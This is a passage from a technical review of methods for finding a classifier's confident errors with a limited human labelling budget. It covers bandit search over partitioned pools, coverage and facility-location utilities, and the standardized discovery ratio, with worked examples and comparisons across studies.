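The method found more than a third of the errors involving beds but almost none of the 207 involving a woman at a table. A firm that saw only the successful diagnoses would have no sign that the table errors were so common. The method also found errors that nobody had planted, such as hospital rooms labelled "bathroom" because they had a sink and a counter.

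Testing on planted weaknesses may make these methods look better than they are. Vandenhof and Law removed a cluster of similar texts, Han and colleagues removed whole subjects, and Sharifi Noorian and colleagues removed objects that have names. Each of these leaves a gap that words or objects can describe, and the methods also give or collect guidance as words or objects. Errors without such a simple description would probably be harder to find. The classifiers were also small by the standards of 2026, and none was a large language model.

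One possible remedy is to ask people for a different kind of error. In *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data* (Lippmann, Spaan and Yang, 2024), participants explained a confident error, then suggested another possible cause, and wrote new training texts based on each answer. People may find it hard to think of a different cause. In one film review, replacing "haphazard" with "thoughtless" had caused the error. When asked for another cause, a participant suggested replacing "bad" with "evil", which is the same kind of substitution.

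Retraining small language models on texts that people wrote in this way reduced confident errors by an average of 15.78%, compared with 22.37% when GPT-3.5 did the explaining and writing. Half of the descriptions used to write these texts concerned blind spots that were already known, so the averages don't show how much the new ideas contributed. Lippmann and colleagues had no list of the models' true blind spots in these experiments, and they treat the drop in errors as only indirect evidence that the texts covered some of them.

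## How does a bandit algorithm choose which inputs a human should check?

In the methods described so far, people supply inputs or ideas about where a classifier fails. In Lakkaraju and colleagues' method, they only give the true label of each page that an algorithm picks from a pool. The algorithm first divides the pool into regions of similar pages. It then tries a page from each region and picks more from the regions where it finds errors. Lakkaraju and colleagues presented this in 2017 as the first algorithm for finding confident errors, and it did better than simpler searches in their experiments. However, they had planted the weaknesses themselves in most of these experiments, and a later re-run found a much smaller advantage.

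### The search problem

Lakkaraju and colleagues treat the classifier as a black box that returns a label and a confidence score. The search doesn't require the training data or any knowledge of how the classifier works, which suits a court or hospital that uses a model it can't inspect.

The advertising firm's pool would be the pages confidently labelled benign, its critical class, so any wrong label in the pool is a confident error. The budget B is the number of pages that the reviewer can label. Checking a page x has the utility

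u(x) = [1 if x is a confident error, otherwise 0] − γ × cost(x)

The cost and its weight, γ, are both between 0 and 1. If a page has a cost of 0.5 and γ is 0.2, checking it has a utility of 0.9 if the label is wrong and −0.1 if it is right. The problem is to choose B pages, one at a time, to maximize total utility. Each choice can depend on the reviewer's earlier answers. Every error adds 1 before the weighted cost is subtracted, even if it closely resembles earlier errors, so this utility doesn't reward variety.

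### Dividing the pool into regions

If two pages have similar words and similar scores, the classifier has probably treated them similarly, so when one turns out to be an error, the other is more likely to be one too. Lakkaraju and colleagues use this idea to divide the pool, a step they call descriptive space partitioning.

A standard algorithm first lists combinations of features that often occur together in the pool. Each combination is a pattern, such as "football" present AND "kill" absent, and it covers all the pages that meet its conditions. Every pattern then gets a cost, which is a weighted sum of five quantities:

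| Quantity | Effect on the cost |
|---|---|
| Distance of the pages' features from the centre of their own group | Raises it |
| Distance of the pages' features from the centres of other groups | Lowers it |
| Distance of the pages' scores from their own group's mean score | Raises it |
| Distance of the pages' scores from other groups' mean scores | Lowers it |
| Number of conditions in the pattern | Raises it |

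A pattern that scores well therefore describes a compact, distinct group of pages in a few words. The short description also helps developers see what kind of page a region contains.

The algorithm must choose a set of patterns that together cover every page in the pool at the lowest total weight. This is the weighted set cover problem, and nobody knows a fast method that always finds the best answer. Lakkaraju and colleagues instead use a greedy method, which counts the uncovered pages that match each pattern and divides that count by the pattern's weight. It adds the pattern with the highest ratio and repeats until every page has a region.

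Suppose one pattern covers 40 pages at a cost of 10 and another covers 60 pages at a cost of 20. The ratios of pages to cost are 4 and 3, so the method adds the smaller pattern first. If that pattern also covers 30 of the larger one's 60 pages, the larger one's ratio drops to 1.5, and a third pattern may then have a higher ratio. The method assigns a page covered by several chosen patterns to the region with the nearest centre.

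For a pool of N pages, the greedy method guarantees a total cost of at most about ln N times the lowest possible cost. This limit is loose, since ln N is 7.6 for a pool of 2,000 pages. It also assumes that all the costs are positive, so the two quantities that lower a cost must not outweigh the others. The guarantee covers only the partition's cost, and a partition with a nearly optimal cost can still have the errors spread evenly over its regions.

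### Choosing the next region

The second step treats each region as one arm of a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem named after slot machines. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and can play one at a time. Garivier and Moulines (2008) describe the gambler's dilemma in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*. Always playing the machine that currently looks best (exploiting) may keep the gambler from discovering a better one, but continuing to try all of them (exploring) wastes plays on bad machines.

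The upper-confidence rule, usually shortened to UCB, deals with this by giving every region a score:

score of region i = ū(i) + √(2 ln n / n(i))

Here ū(i) is the average utility of the checks made in region i, n(i) is the number of those checks, and n is the number of checks in all regions. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty that shrinks as checks in the region accumulate. The algorithm picks the region with the highest score and draws a random page from it for the reviewer to label. It can therefore choose a region because earlier checks there found errors or because too little is known about it.

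The standard rule assumes that a machine's payout never changes, but a region of a pool has a limited number of pages, so each page the reviewer reads changes the share of errors among the rest. In a region of 16 pages with 4 errors, finding an error lowers that share from 25% to 20% (3 of 15), while reading a correctly labeled page raises it to 27% (4 of 15). If the reviewer has found a higher share of errors than the region had at the start, the unread pages have a lower share, and a region she has read completely has no errors left to find.

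Discounted UCB, which Garivier and Moulines analyse, is meant for payouts that can change at any moment. It therefore multiplies the weight of every past result by a fixed factor after each check, even if the reviewer hasn't returned to the region that the result came from. With a factor of 0.8, a result from five checks ago counts for about a third of a new one.

Lakkaraju and colleagues replace the fixed factor with a weight based on how far the search has emptied the region:

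weight of an old result = pages left in the region now / pages left just after that result

(The paper inverts the ratio in the sentence that introduces the formula.) If the region had 16 pages left after an earlier check and has 12 left now, the result of that check has a weight of 12/16 = 0.75. If nobody has checked the region since, the weight stays at 1. The average ū(i) becomes a weighted average, and n(i) becomes the sum of the weights in region i. Lakkaraju and colleagues call this algorithm Bandit for Unknown Unknowns, or UUB. Unlike discounted UCB, it has no discount factor to set.

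The weights are hard to justify because the algorithm draws pages from a region at random, so the order in which errors turned up gives no information about the pages that remain. Two errors followed by two right labels are the same evidence as the reverse order, yet the weighted average is lower when the errors come first. Down-weighting old results also makes n(i) smaller and the bonus larger, and this may be what helps in practice. Lakkaraju and colleagues don't test the effect on the bonus separately from the effect on the average.

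### A small search by hand

Suppose the firm's pool has three regions of ten pages each, containing pages about sport, family history and recipes. To keep the arithmetic short, labels cost nothing. The algorithm begins with one page from each region. The family-history page is an error, and the other two have the right label. The scores then decide each further check:

| Check | Sport | Family history | Recipes | Region chosen | Result |
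|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.48 | 2.48 | 1.48 | Family history | Error |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2.20 | 1.65 | Family history | Right label |
| 6 | 1.75 | 1.70 | 1.75 | Sport (tied) | Right label |
| 7 | 1.35 | 1.76 | 1.85 | Recipes | Error |
| 8 | 1.40 | 1.81 | 1.93 | Recipes | |

The family-history score before check 6 shows how the formula works. The reviewer has read three pages there, leaving 9, then 8, then 7 unread, so the weights are 7/9, 7/8 and 1, which add up to 2.65. The first two results were errors, so the weighted average is (0.78 + 0.88) / 2.65 = 0.62. The weights in all three regions add up to 4.65, so the bonus is √(2 × ln 4.65 / 2.65) = 1.08. Adding the average and the bonus gives a score of 1.70.

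Sport and recipes have yielded no errors at that point, but each has been checked only once, and their bonus of 1.75 is just enough to give them the highest scores. The search tries both, finds an error among the recipes, and stays there for check 8. A purely greedy search would have stayed with family history, the only region with a positive average, and returned to recipes later.

The example also shows that the bonus dominates when there are few checks per region. A firm with 50 regions and a budget of 100 checks would use half of them just to check each region once.

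### The four datasets

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on four collections of text and images. Later papers on this problem have reused them and refer to them by the short names in the table.

| Short name | Contents | Critical class | Source of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pang05 | 10,000 sentences from film reviews, positive or negative | Positive | Groups of negative sentences removed from the training data |
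| Pang04 | 10,000 sentences about films, subjective or objective | Objective | Groups of sentences removed in the same way |
| McAuley15 | 50,000 Amazon reviews, positive or negative | Positive | Training on electronics, testing on books |
| Kaggle13 | 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs | Cat | Only black dogs and non-black cats in the training data |

They used a threshold of 0.65, a budget of 20% of the pool and a γ of 0.2, and averaged UUB's results over 100 runs. Every photograph had a cost of 1, so an error was worth 0.8 and a correct label was worth −0.2. For text, the cost rose with the number of words. The main results are for decision trees, and an appendix gives results for other types of classifier, including a small neural network.

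The later versions of these datasets are not the originals, which matters when comparing results across papers. Bansal and Weld rebuilt all four because Lakkaraju and colleagues had released neither their code nor their data. For the film sentences, they trained a decision tree and removed all the training examples in one randomly chosen leaf, a group that meets the same series of conditions. For the photographs, they paid workers to rate how black each animal was from 1 to 5, then removed the cats rated 5 from the training data and made "dog" the critical class. The typical confident error in their version is therefore a black cat labelled "dog", rather than the original's white dog labelled "cat".

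### How well did the search work?

The bandit can help only if some regions hold many more errors than others. Lakkaraju and colleagues used entropy to measure how evenly errors are spread across regions. If p is the fraction of all errors that lie in a given region, the entropy is the sum of −p × log₂ p over the regions. Forty errors spread evenly over four regions give an entropy of 2, while 34 errors in one region and 2 in each of the others give 0.85.

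The entropy of their partitions was about 32–37% below that of random partitions with the same number and sizes of regions, so the errors were concentrated, though not in a single place. With 16 regions of equal size, for example, a random partition would have an entropy of about 4. A 35% reduction would bring it to 2.6, the same as if the errors were spread evenly over about 6 of the regions.

The partitions also had lower entropy than those from k-means, a common clustering method, whether k-means used features, scores or both. That comparison is harder to interpret because entropy also depends on the number and sizes of the regions. For example, a useless partition that put the whole pool in one region would have an entropy of 0.

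Lakkaraju and colleagues compared ways of choosing regions by cumulative regret, which is the total utility of an ideal search minus that of the search under test. The ideal search always picks the region with the highest expected utility at that moment. A proof in *Rotting Bandits* (Levine, Crammer and Mannor, 2017) supports this choice of ideal. If the machines' expected payouts can only fall as a gambler plays them, a gambler who knew those payouts would do best by always playing the machine with the highest current one. In a pool, this means emptying the richest region and then moving on to the next richest. *Rotting bandits are not harder than stochastic ones* (2018) likewise measures regret against the best way of dividing plays among the machines, rather than against a single best machine.

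Given the same regions, UUB had the lowest regret on three of the four datasets. The competing rules included random choice, greedy choice, standard UCB and discounted UCB with factors of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. On the Amazon reviews, discounted UCB with a factor of 0.5 did slightly better.

With a discount factor of 0.5, the weights of all past results add up to only about 2, so the averages depend almost entirely on the last few checks. Any region left unchecked for a while gets a very large bonus, so with more than a handful of regions, the rule visits them more or less in turn, regardless of what it finds. If that happened on the Amazon reviews, learning which regions had many errors brought little benefit there. The three factors are also a narrow test of discounted UCB, because they all discount quickly and a factor closer to 1 might have done better.

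Lakkaraju and colleagues then compared the full method with searches that use no regions. One checked inputs at random, and another checked the lowest-scoring inputs in the pool first, starting just above 0.65. Two more picked the inputs least similar to the training data, which UUB has no access to. The full method had lower regret than all of them on every dataset.

One region of the photographs contained mainly white chihuahuas, another white cats and a third brown dogs. The training data had included white cats but no white or brown dogs, so the classifier was likely to get the chihuahuas and brown dogs wrong. The algorithm often chose pictures from the two dog regions and chose less often from the cat region. It returned to the chihuahua region many times early on, until it had used every picture there.

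Bansal and Weld object to measuring searches by cumulative regret because every search has the same regret once it has checked the whole pool. With a budget of 20%, the searches are still far from that point, so the objection doesn't invalidate the comparison. A bigger limitation for the firm is that regret doesn't measure how many hateful pages a search would find with a given budget.

### A re-run by other researchers

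In *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, Maurer and Bennette (2018) tested the bandit again on the rebuilt datasets. They drew 1,000 random samples of 1,000 inputs from each dataset and allowed 100 checks per sample. They divided the number of errors found by the number expected from the confidence scores.

On the photographs, the bandit's median result was no better than that of checking the lowest scores first. On the two collections of film sentences, the bandit, the lowest-score search and two other algorithms performed about equally well. By contrast, the original finding was that the bandit beat the lowest-score search everywhere.

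Several differences could explain it. UUB is designed to find as many errors as possible, whatever the scores predict, so it was not designed for the new measure. The budget was also smaller, 10% of the inputs instead of 20%, which left fewer checks after the opening round.

The features may matter most for the photographs. Lakkaraju and colleagues recorded which of a set of small image patches each picture contained, whereas Maurer and Bennette used compressed raw pixels. Raw pixels mostly record colours and their positions, so a black cat would tend to end up close to a black dog in the same pose. A region that mixes the two has a middling error rate, so the bandit learns little from it.

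### What has to be true for the search to work

The method depends on confident errors clustering together (the clustering assumption) and on the available features distinguishing the clusters (the informative-feature assumption). The classifier may have ignored those features. For example, a classifier that relies on colour gives white cats and white dogs the same label, but a search that also uses nose shape can put them in different regions.

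If the informative-feature assumption fails, no method can beat random checking. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 pages in a pool are errors, and neither the features nor the scores are related to which ones. Every unread page is then equally likely to be an error, whatever the reviewer has found so far, so any method of choosing 200 pages will find 10 errors on average. Lakkaraju and colleagues make the same point by citing the "no free lunch" theorems, which state that no learning method beats blind search on average over all possible problems.

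The clustering assumption can hold while the informative-feature assumption fails. For example, a human reader may see sarcastic abuse as a single blind spot. But if the features only record which words occur, sarcastic pages about football, recipes and politics will fall in different regions, and each region will seem to have a few unrelated errors.

The experiments did little to test either assumption. In the rebuilt film datasets, the missing examples all came from one leaf of a decision tree. A leaf is a list of conditions on words, and the partitioning step describes regions the same way, so the method could easily describe the planted blind spots. In the photographs, the missing groups differed by colour, which almost any description of an image captures. The Amazon reviews are closest to a failure that a firm might meet in practice, because no one chose which reviews would cause errors.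 UUB was the best bandit on every dataset except this one.

### Evidence from language models

*Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how errors in a current model might cluster. When asked whether London or Montreal is further north, GPT-5 answered Montreal. When asked whether someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go north or south, it answered south. Both answers are wrong, and both place the colder city further north. Two answers don't establish a pattern, but a search that followed the first error with similar questions would soon show whether there is one.

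The experiments are relevant to the informative-feature assumption. They used a large collection of online comments that people had tagged in various ways, with the internal activations of Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter language model, as features. An algorithm picked comments and queried whether each belonged to a certain group. A second classifier learned to recognise the group from the answers.

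One simple type of classifier needed only a few hundred answers to recognise comments about women or Christians with high accuracy. For comments tagged "disagree" or "sad", its accuracy hardly improved with fewer than 1,000 answers. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to vocabulary, since comments about Christians share certain words and sad comments often don't.

Accuracy also depended on the choice of features and classifier. For the "disagree" group, replacing the raw activations with features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into simpler components, raised accuracy from about 80% to 83%. A carefully tuned neural network reached 85.8% with only 250 answers. So a group that seems impossible to find with one set-up may be possible to find with another. However, people had defined these groups in advance, and they were not groups of confident errors. A firm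 searching for an unknown blind spot would not know which set-up to tune.

Other recent searches also follow up on errors, but they generate new questions instead of drawing from a fixed pool of predictions. *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* (2025) describes a search that turns paragraphs from a large knowledge base into questions for a model. With a limited budget, the search next chooses paragraphs similar to those that led to earlier errors, directly applying the clustering assumption.

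*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies an upper-confidence rule much like the one above to 12 language models. The search starts from the questions in an existing test. At each step it either writes a question on a new topic or varies an earlier one, for example by changing a name. It favours earlier questions whose follow-ups have often produced failures, with a bonus for those it has followed up less. Unlike UUB, it never runs out of questions in a region, because it can always write another variation.

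For Grok 4.1 Fast, between 35% and 47% of the questions led to failures, depending on which test supplied the starting questions. This is a hit rate, not the model's error rate in ordinary use.

ProbeLLM also has no human oracle. A language model with web search and a programming tool writes each question and works out the reference answer, and a program checks the tested model's answer against it. These checks are far cheaper than a trained reviewer's, but if the reference answer is wrong, a correct answer from the tested model will count as a failure. Huang and colleagues reduce this risk by restricting the search to questions with a definite answer. That would exclude many of the advertising firm's hard cases, where people have to judge whether a page is hateful. The search also doesn't use the tested model's confidence, so some of the failures it finds may be known unknowns.

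## How can a search cover many weaknesses instead of one?

A search that values every error equally gains nothing by leaving a region where errors are plentiful. Using the photographs of cats and dogs, Bansal and Weld examined the first five errors found by the ideal version of Lakkaraju and colleagues' bandit, which always draws from the region richest in errors. Most were striped tabby cats near what looked like a cage, which the classifier had labelled "dog". The weakness Bansal and Weld had planted concerned black cats, so a developer would have learned little about it from these photographs.

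They proposed scoring a search by how well its errors cover the pool. Their search scored higher than the bandit on this measure, but in a later test it did worse than simply checking the least confident predictions.

### What counting errors leaves out

Bansal and Weld have three complaints about counting errors, which apply equally to the advertising firm:

- A near-duplicate earns as much as a new kind of error. If the firm has already found five missed pages of abuse about dwarves, a sixth counts as much as the first one about data miners.
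- The extent of a blind spot goes unrewarded. Five almost identical pages about dwarves count the same as five that range from jokes to threats, although the varied ones reveal more about where the classifier fails.
- A rare error counts like a common one. A missed page unlike anything else in the pool earns as much as one with thousands of similar pages around it, many of which the classifier may also have mislabelled.

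Their alternative is the coverage utility. If Q is the set of checked pages and S contains those that turned out to be errors, then

U(Q) = sum over every page x in the pool of c(x) × (similarity of x to the nearest error in S)

As before, c(x) is the confidence score. The similarity falls from 1 towards 0 as the distance between two pages' features grows, and it is 0 for every page until the search finds an error. An error is meant to "cover" the pages around it, because developers can learn from it how the classifier behaves there. Whoever runs the search decides how quickly similarity falls. If it falls very fast, each error covers only itself, and the utility is little more than a count of errors.

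Suppose the pool has six pages about family history and four recipes, and the classifier labels all ten benign with a score of 0.9. Any two pages have a similarity of 0.8 if they are in the same group and 0 otherwise. The firm can check only two pages.

| Errors found | Count | Coverage utility |
|---|---|---|
| One family-history page | 1 | 0.9 × (1 + 5 × 0.8) = 4.50 |
| Two family-history pages | 2 | 0.9 × (2 + 4 × 0.8) = 4.68 |
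| One family-history page and one recipe | 2 | 0.9 × (1 + 5 × 0.8 + 1 + 3 × 0.8) = 7.56 |

A second family-history error adds only 0.18, while an error among the recipes adds 3.06. Mathematicians call this kind of diminishing returns submodularity. An error never adds more to a set of findings than it would have added to just part of that set.

### What the guarantee covers

With ten pages and two checks, one could compare all 45 possible pairs. With 1,000 pages and 100 checks, there are more than 10^139 possible sets. Bansal and Weld prove that, even with a list of all the errors, finding the best set is at least as hard as the set cover problem, which also came up in dividing the pool into regions for the bandit.

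Someone with such a list can still do well by adding, at each step, the error that raises the utility most. Suppose the best possible set has B errors. Adding all of them to the current set would close the gap to the best possible utility. Because of diminishing returns, at least one of them must close at least 1/B of the gap by itself. After B steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/B)^B of the original, which is never more than 1/e, or about 37%, so this greedy method always reaches at least 63% of the best possible utility.

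A real searcher doesn't have the list, so any page she checks may have the right label and add nothing. Bansal and Weld say that their search has no worst-case guarantee, and a theorem by Nguyen and Garnett (2022), in *Nonmyopic Multiclass Active Search with Diminishing Returns for Diverse Discovery*, suggests that a better algorithm won't fix this. They study searches for rare items of several classes, in which each further find from the same class is worth less. They prove that no method that runs in a reasonable time can guarantee any fixed fraction of what an ideal search would achieve. Their proof constructs a case in which a few secret points encode the location of a large group of targets, and a search is extremely unlikely to find those points. The theorem assumes a utility that can grow without limit, so it doesn't strictly apply to the coverage utility, but errors in a firm's pool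 can be hidden in much the same way.

The guarantee does carry over if every checked input counts, whether or not it is an error. *Uncertainty Herding* (Bae, Oliveira and Sutherland, 2024) uses almost the same formula to choose training data, but lets every labelled input cover its neighbours. The searcher can then calculate what each check will add before making it. But if the firm used this formula, a harmless page would count as much as a missed hateful one. *Uncertainty Herding* also weights the pool by uncertainty instead of confidence, so the white dog would again count for little.

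### The search and its results

Bansal and Weld's search multiplies what a page would add, if it were an error, by the estimated chance that it is one. The initial estimate comes from the confidence score. The search then updates it for each group of similar pages:

new estimate = (λ × initial estimate + errors found in the group) / (λ + checks in the group)

The constant λ sets how much weight the initial estimate keeps. Suppose λ is 1 in the example and the initial estimate is 0.1 for every page. If the first check finds an error in family history, the estimate for that group rises to 0.55. Another check there has an expected gain of 0.55 × 0.18 = 0.10, compared with 0.1 × 3.06 = 0.31 for a recipe. The search therefore moves to the recipes, although an error there seems much less likely. With a larger budget, it would return to family history only after finding three correctly labelled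 recipes in a row.

They tested this on their rebuilt versions of the four datasets:

| Dataset | Gain in coverage utility over the bandit | Share of the all-knowing greedy search's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Film sentences, subjective or objective | 24% | 63% |
| Film sentences, positive or negative | 43% | 59% |
| Amazon reviews | 42% | 74% |
| Cats and dogs | 46% | 48% |

Bansal and Weld acknowledge that the bandit was bound to do poorly here because it was designed for a different goal. They did help it a little by letting it pick the most promising input within each region. The all-knowing search may not find the best possible set either, so in the worst case, 48% of its utility would be about 30% of the true maximum.

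In these experiments, checking the least confident predictions first also achieved better coverage than the bandit, though worse than the new search. The new search did better when its initial estimates came from the confidence scores than when they were the same for every input. Low scores were therefore a useful guide even on a measure meant for confident errors.

### The simple search that scored higher

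Maurer and Bennette compared the two searches again in the re-run where they tested the bandit. Checking the least confident predictions gave a higher median coverage utility on all four datasets, the opposite of what Bansal and Weld reported.

Maurer and Bennette's explanation is that the utility rewards errors *near* confident predictions, even when the errors themselves are not confident. The score c(x) in the formula belongs to the page being covered, and the score of the error that covers it hardly matters. Suppose one of the six family-history pages has a score of 0.66 and the other five have 0.95. Finding that the 0.66 page is an error gives a utility of 4.46, and finding that a 0.95 page is an error gives 4.52. If the scores are accurate, the 0.66 page has a 34% chance of being an error and each of the others has a 5% chance. A search that starts with the lowest scores therefore gets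 almost the same reward nearly seven times as often. Maurer and Bennette found that such a search turned up more errors than the coverage search. Their facility-location method instead ties the reward to the error's own score.

The arithmetic supports this diagnosis but doesn't explain why the original experiments had the opposite result. Bansal and Weld used pools of up to 5,000 inputs instead of 1,000, so the same number of checks covered a much smaller share of each pool. They also used a smaller network for the photographs. Either difference could have affected the results. Maurer and Bennette were introducing a rival method, which is a reason for caution, but with a thousand samples per dataset, chance is unlikely to explain their result.

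Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020) found a milder version of the same result in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*. They ran each search 1,000 times on photographs of pets, faces and footwear, with 50 checks from a pool of 2,000. The coverage search and the low-confidence search both scored well on coverage utility, but they found many errors largely because they checked photographs with lower confidence scores. The firm gains little from a high coverage utility if it comes from pages just above the threshold.

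### Does a reward for variety produce variety?

Bennette and colleagues also measured how widely each search spread its checks, using the average distance from a photograph in the pool to the nearest one checked. The bandit, the coverage search, the low-confidence search and random sampling spread their checks about equally widely. Bennette and colleagues concluded that searches probably don't stay in one area with many errors. In a follow-up, *Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors* (2021), Bennette, Dufek and colleagues wrote that a diversity reward "may not be of practical concern".

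That claim is stronger than the evidence supports, because the measure includes every photograph checked, whereas Bansal and Weld's complaint was about the errors found. A search could check 50 pages spread across the pool and still reveal only one blind spot, if the ten errors it found were all abuse about dwarves. The distances also came from compressed pixels, which are a poor guide to whether two photographs fool a classifier for the same reason.

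Nguyen and Garnett measured the variety of the finds. In one experiment, they searched a collection of over 100,000 chemical compounds for nine rare classes of active ones, with 500 checks. A search that counted all finds equally found 415 active compounds on average. Another scored m finds in a class at ln(1 + m), so that the tenth was worth much less than the first, and it found only 269. But its total score was equal to that of about 12 finds in each of the nine classes, compared with about 4 for the first search. The reward therefore produced more variety, with about a third fewer finds. But the method has to be given the number of classes in advance, and nobody can give the firm a list of its classifier's blind spots.

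Researchers who test neural networks have tried to count weaknesses without such a list. The simplest way is to treat each combination of true and predicted class as one type of error, as *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (2025) does. For handwritten digits this gives 90 types, such as a 7 labelled "1". This method doesn't help the firm, because its critical errors would all be of one type, hateful pages labelled benign.

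*DeepGD* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) instead grouped misclassified images by their visual features and their true and predicted classes, and counted each group as one fault. The method looks for a set of images that have uncertain predictions and differ from one another. It was tested on six combinations of a small image classifier and a dataset. The table gives the average number of faults found, as a share of the most that the same number of checks could have revealed.

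| Checks | Random | Lowest confidence first | DeepGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12% | 44% | 47% |
| 300 | 21% | 56% | 58% |
| 500 | 31% | 70% | 72% |

The low-confidence search does not reward variety, yet it found more than twice as many distinct faults as random checking at every budget. Adding diversity raised the share of faults found by only 2 or 3 percentage points. Even this gain may be overstated, because Aghababaeyan and colleagues used the same image-recognition network to choose diverse images and to group the errors into faults. They also counted every wrong prediction, whatever its score. Many of these faults would therefore be known unknowns, which the firm's reviewer sees anyway.

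Later results for classifiers are similar. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) reports that its new method found 374 distinct failures on a dataset with 100 classes, compared with 360 for a search guided by uncertainty alone. *Rethinking Diversity in Deep Neural Network Testing* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) argues that testers should drop diversity and choose the inputs most likely to be misclassified. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) partly supports this. It recommends checking the inputs with the highest surprise scores for the model to find faults, but finds diverse inputs better for estimating performance, and for retraining when the budget is large.

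Part of the reason may be that a search that finds more errors tends to find more kinds of error. In Huang and colleagues' tests of language models, models with higher error rates tended to have more groups of failures (a correlation of 0.86). They take this as a sign that weaker models fail in more varied ways, although sorting more failures would usually produce more groups anyway.

Tests on language models give mixed support for varying the test inputs. *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications* (2025) found that choosing varied inputs revealed somewhat more failures overall, but the benefit depended heavily on the task, and two of the variants were not significantly better than random choice. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) trained a program to write questions about images, rewarding it both for making a model fail and for varying the failures.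 About 48% of its questions led to failures, compared with 40% for the strongest earlier method, and they covered a wider range of skills, but a slightly larger share of them were invalid.

The best recent argument for coverage comes from robotics. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) tested a four-legged robot. A trial counted as a failure if the robot strayed too far from its intended speed. The search that aimed for coverage found more varied failures, and more of the severe ones, than a search that concentrated on trials close to the failure threshold, much as a low-confidence search concentrates on predictions just above τ. The threshold-focused search often missed the severe failures. The comparison used only two runs of 30 trials each and did not involve people labelling a classifier's predictions.

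## Does a search find more errors than the confidence scores already predict?

A calibrated classifier is wrong on 30% of the predictions it makes with a confidence score of 0.7. These errors are above the usual threshold of 0.65, so a search that finds them looks successful even though the scores already predict how many there are. Maurer and Bennette raised this objection to both the bandit and the coverage search in 2018, and proposed comparing the number of errors a search finds with the number the scores predict. In later tests using that standard, both searches did about as well as random checks. A newer method, which starts with predictions unusually easy to overturn, did better on all six datasets tried, though the classifiers were small.

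### Confident errors and overconfidence

A classifier can make individual confident errors without being overconfident, because overconfidence is a property of many predictions taken together. Suppose the advertising firm has 1,000 pages that its classifier labelled benign with a score of 0.9. If 100 of them are hateful, the classifier is perfectly calibrated at this score. All 100 are still confident errors, and each puts a client's advertisement next to hateful content.

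If 250 of the pages are hateful, accuracy is 75% and the classifier is overconfident by 15 percentage points. There are 150 more errors than the scores predict, but nobody can tell which 150 of the 250 are the surplus. A search can therefore look for groups of predictions with more errors than their scores predict, but it can't identify any single error as part of the surplus.

### The standardized discovery ratio

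Maurer and Bennette's measure is the standardized discovery ratio, or SDR:

SDR = errors found / sum of (1 − c) over all the inputs checked

The denominator is the number of errors the scores predict. If the firm checks 50 pages with a score of 0.9, the scores predict 50 × 0.1 = 5 errors. If it finds 10, the ratio is 2. If it checks 50 pages with a score of 0.66 and finds 17 errors, the ratio is only 1, because the scores predict 50 × 0.34 = 17.

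Maurer and Bennette adapted the ratio from the standardized mortality ratio in medical statistics, which divides the deaths in a group of patients by the number expected from their initial risk. A hospital that treats very ill patients can have many deaths but a low ratio. Similarly, a search that checks the predictions with the lowest confidence scores first can find many errors without finding more than expected.

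The ratio becomes unstable at high scores. In fifty checks at a score of 0.99, the expected number of errors is 0.5, so a single error gives a ratio of 2, and a calibrated classifier would produce at least one error 39% of the time. In fifty checks at 0.9, a ratio of 2 or more would occur by chance only about 2.5% of the time. If every score is exactly 1, the expected number of errors is zero and the ratio is undefined. This is a problem because a quarter of the errors in Beat the Machine had a confidence of 100%. Researchers can average the ratio over hundreds of simulated searches, but a firm usually runs its search once.

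### When does a ratio above 1 prove overconfidence?

A 2020 theorem by Bennette and colleagues applies when the checked inputs are a sufficiently large random sample from the pool. In that case, if the expected ratio is above 1, the classifier is right less often than its score implies for at least one confidence level.

The proof assumes the opposite, that accuracy is at least as high as confidence at every level. A randomly drawn input with score c then has at most a 1 − c chance of being an error. Adding these chances gives at most the number of errors that the scores predict, so the expected ratio can't exceed 1. (The printed proof treats the average of a ratio as a ratio of averages, which is wrong in general. The theorem still holds, because the lower part is a constant once the scores of the sample are fixed.)

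A random sample can have an expected ratio of 1 or less even when the classifier is overconfident at some scores. This can happen if, for example, it is overconfident at 0.9 but underconfident at 0.7.

The theorem also doesn't apply to a search, because a search doesn't draw its inputs at random. Suppose the firm has 100 pages with a score of 0.9, of which 10 are hateful, so the classifier is calibrated. All 10 are among the 20 pages about family history. A search that checks only those 20 pages finds 10 errors where the scores predict 2, a ratio of 5. The classifier still isn't overconfident at 0.9 overall, because its score is too high for the family history pages but too low for the other 80.

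For this reason, Bennette and colleagues say only that a high ratio from a search suggests overconfidence. This distinction may not matter to the firm, which wants to know about the family-history pages. If the ratio stays above 1 over many searches of a calibrated classifier, the search is using information about errors that is missing from the scores.

But if the classifier is overconfident throughout the pool, every search gets a high ratio, even one that picks pages at random. The fair comparison is therefore with the ratio from random checks of the same pool, which may be well above or below 1.

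### Facility-location search

Maurer and Bennette designed a search around their objection. Its name comes from a planning problem in which a company chooses sites for its facilities, weighing the reward from each site against the distance to its customers. In the search, each error found plays the part of a facility, and the inputs in the pool are the customers. If S is the set of errors found so far, the search tries to maximize

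W = sum over errors in S of log(1/(1 − c)) − average distance from an input in the pool to the nearest error in S

If the classifier were calibrated, finding one error at score c would take 1/(1 − c) checks on average, which is 10 checks at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. Taking the logarithm reduces these to rewards of 2.3 and 4.6, so that the search doesn't use its whole budget on extremely rare errors. The distance term favours errors spread across the pool, as the coverage utility does. But the coverage utility gave nearly the same reward to errors at 0.66 and 0.95, while this utility gives them 1.1 and 3.0.

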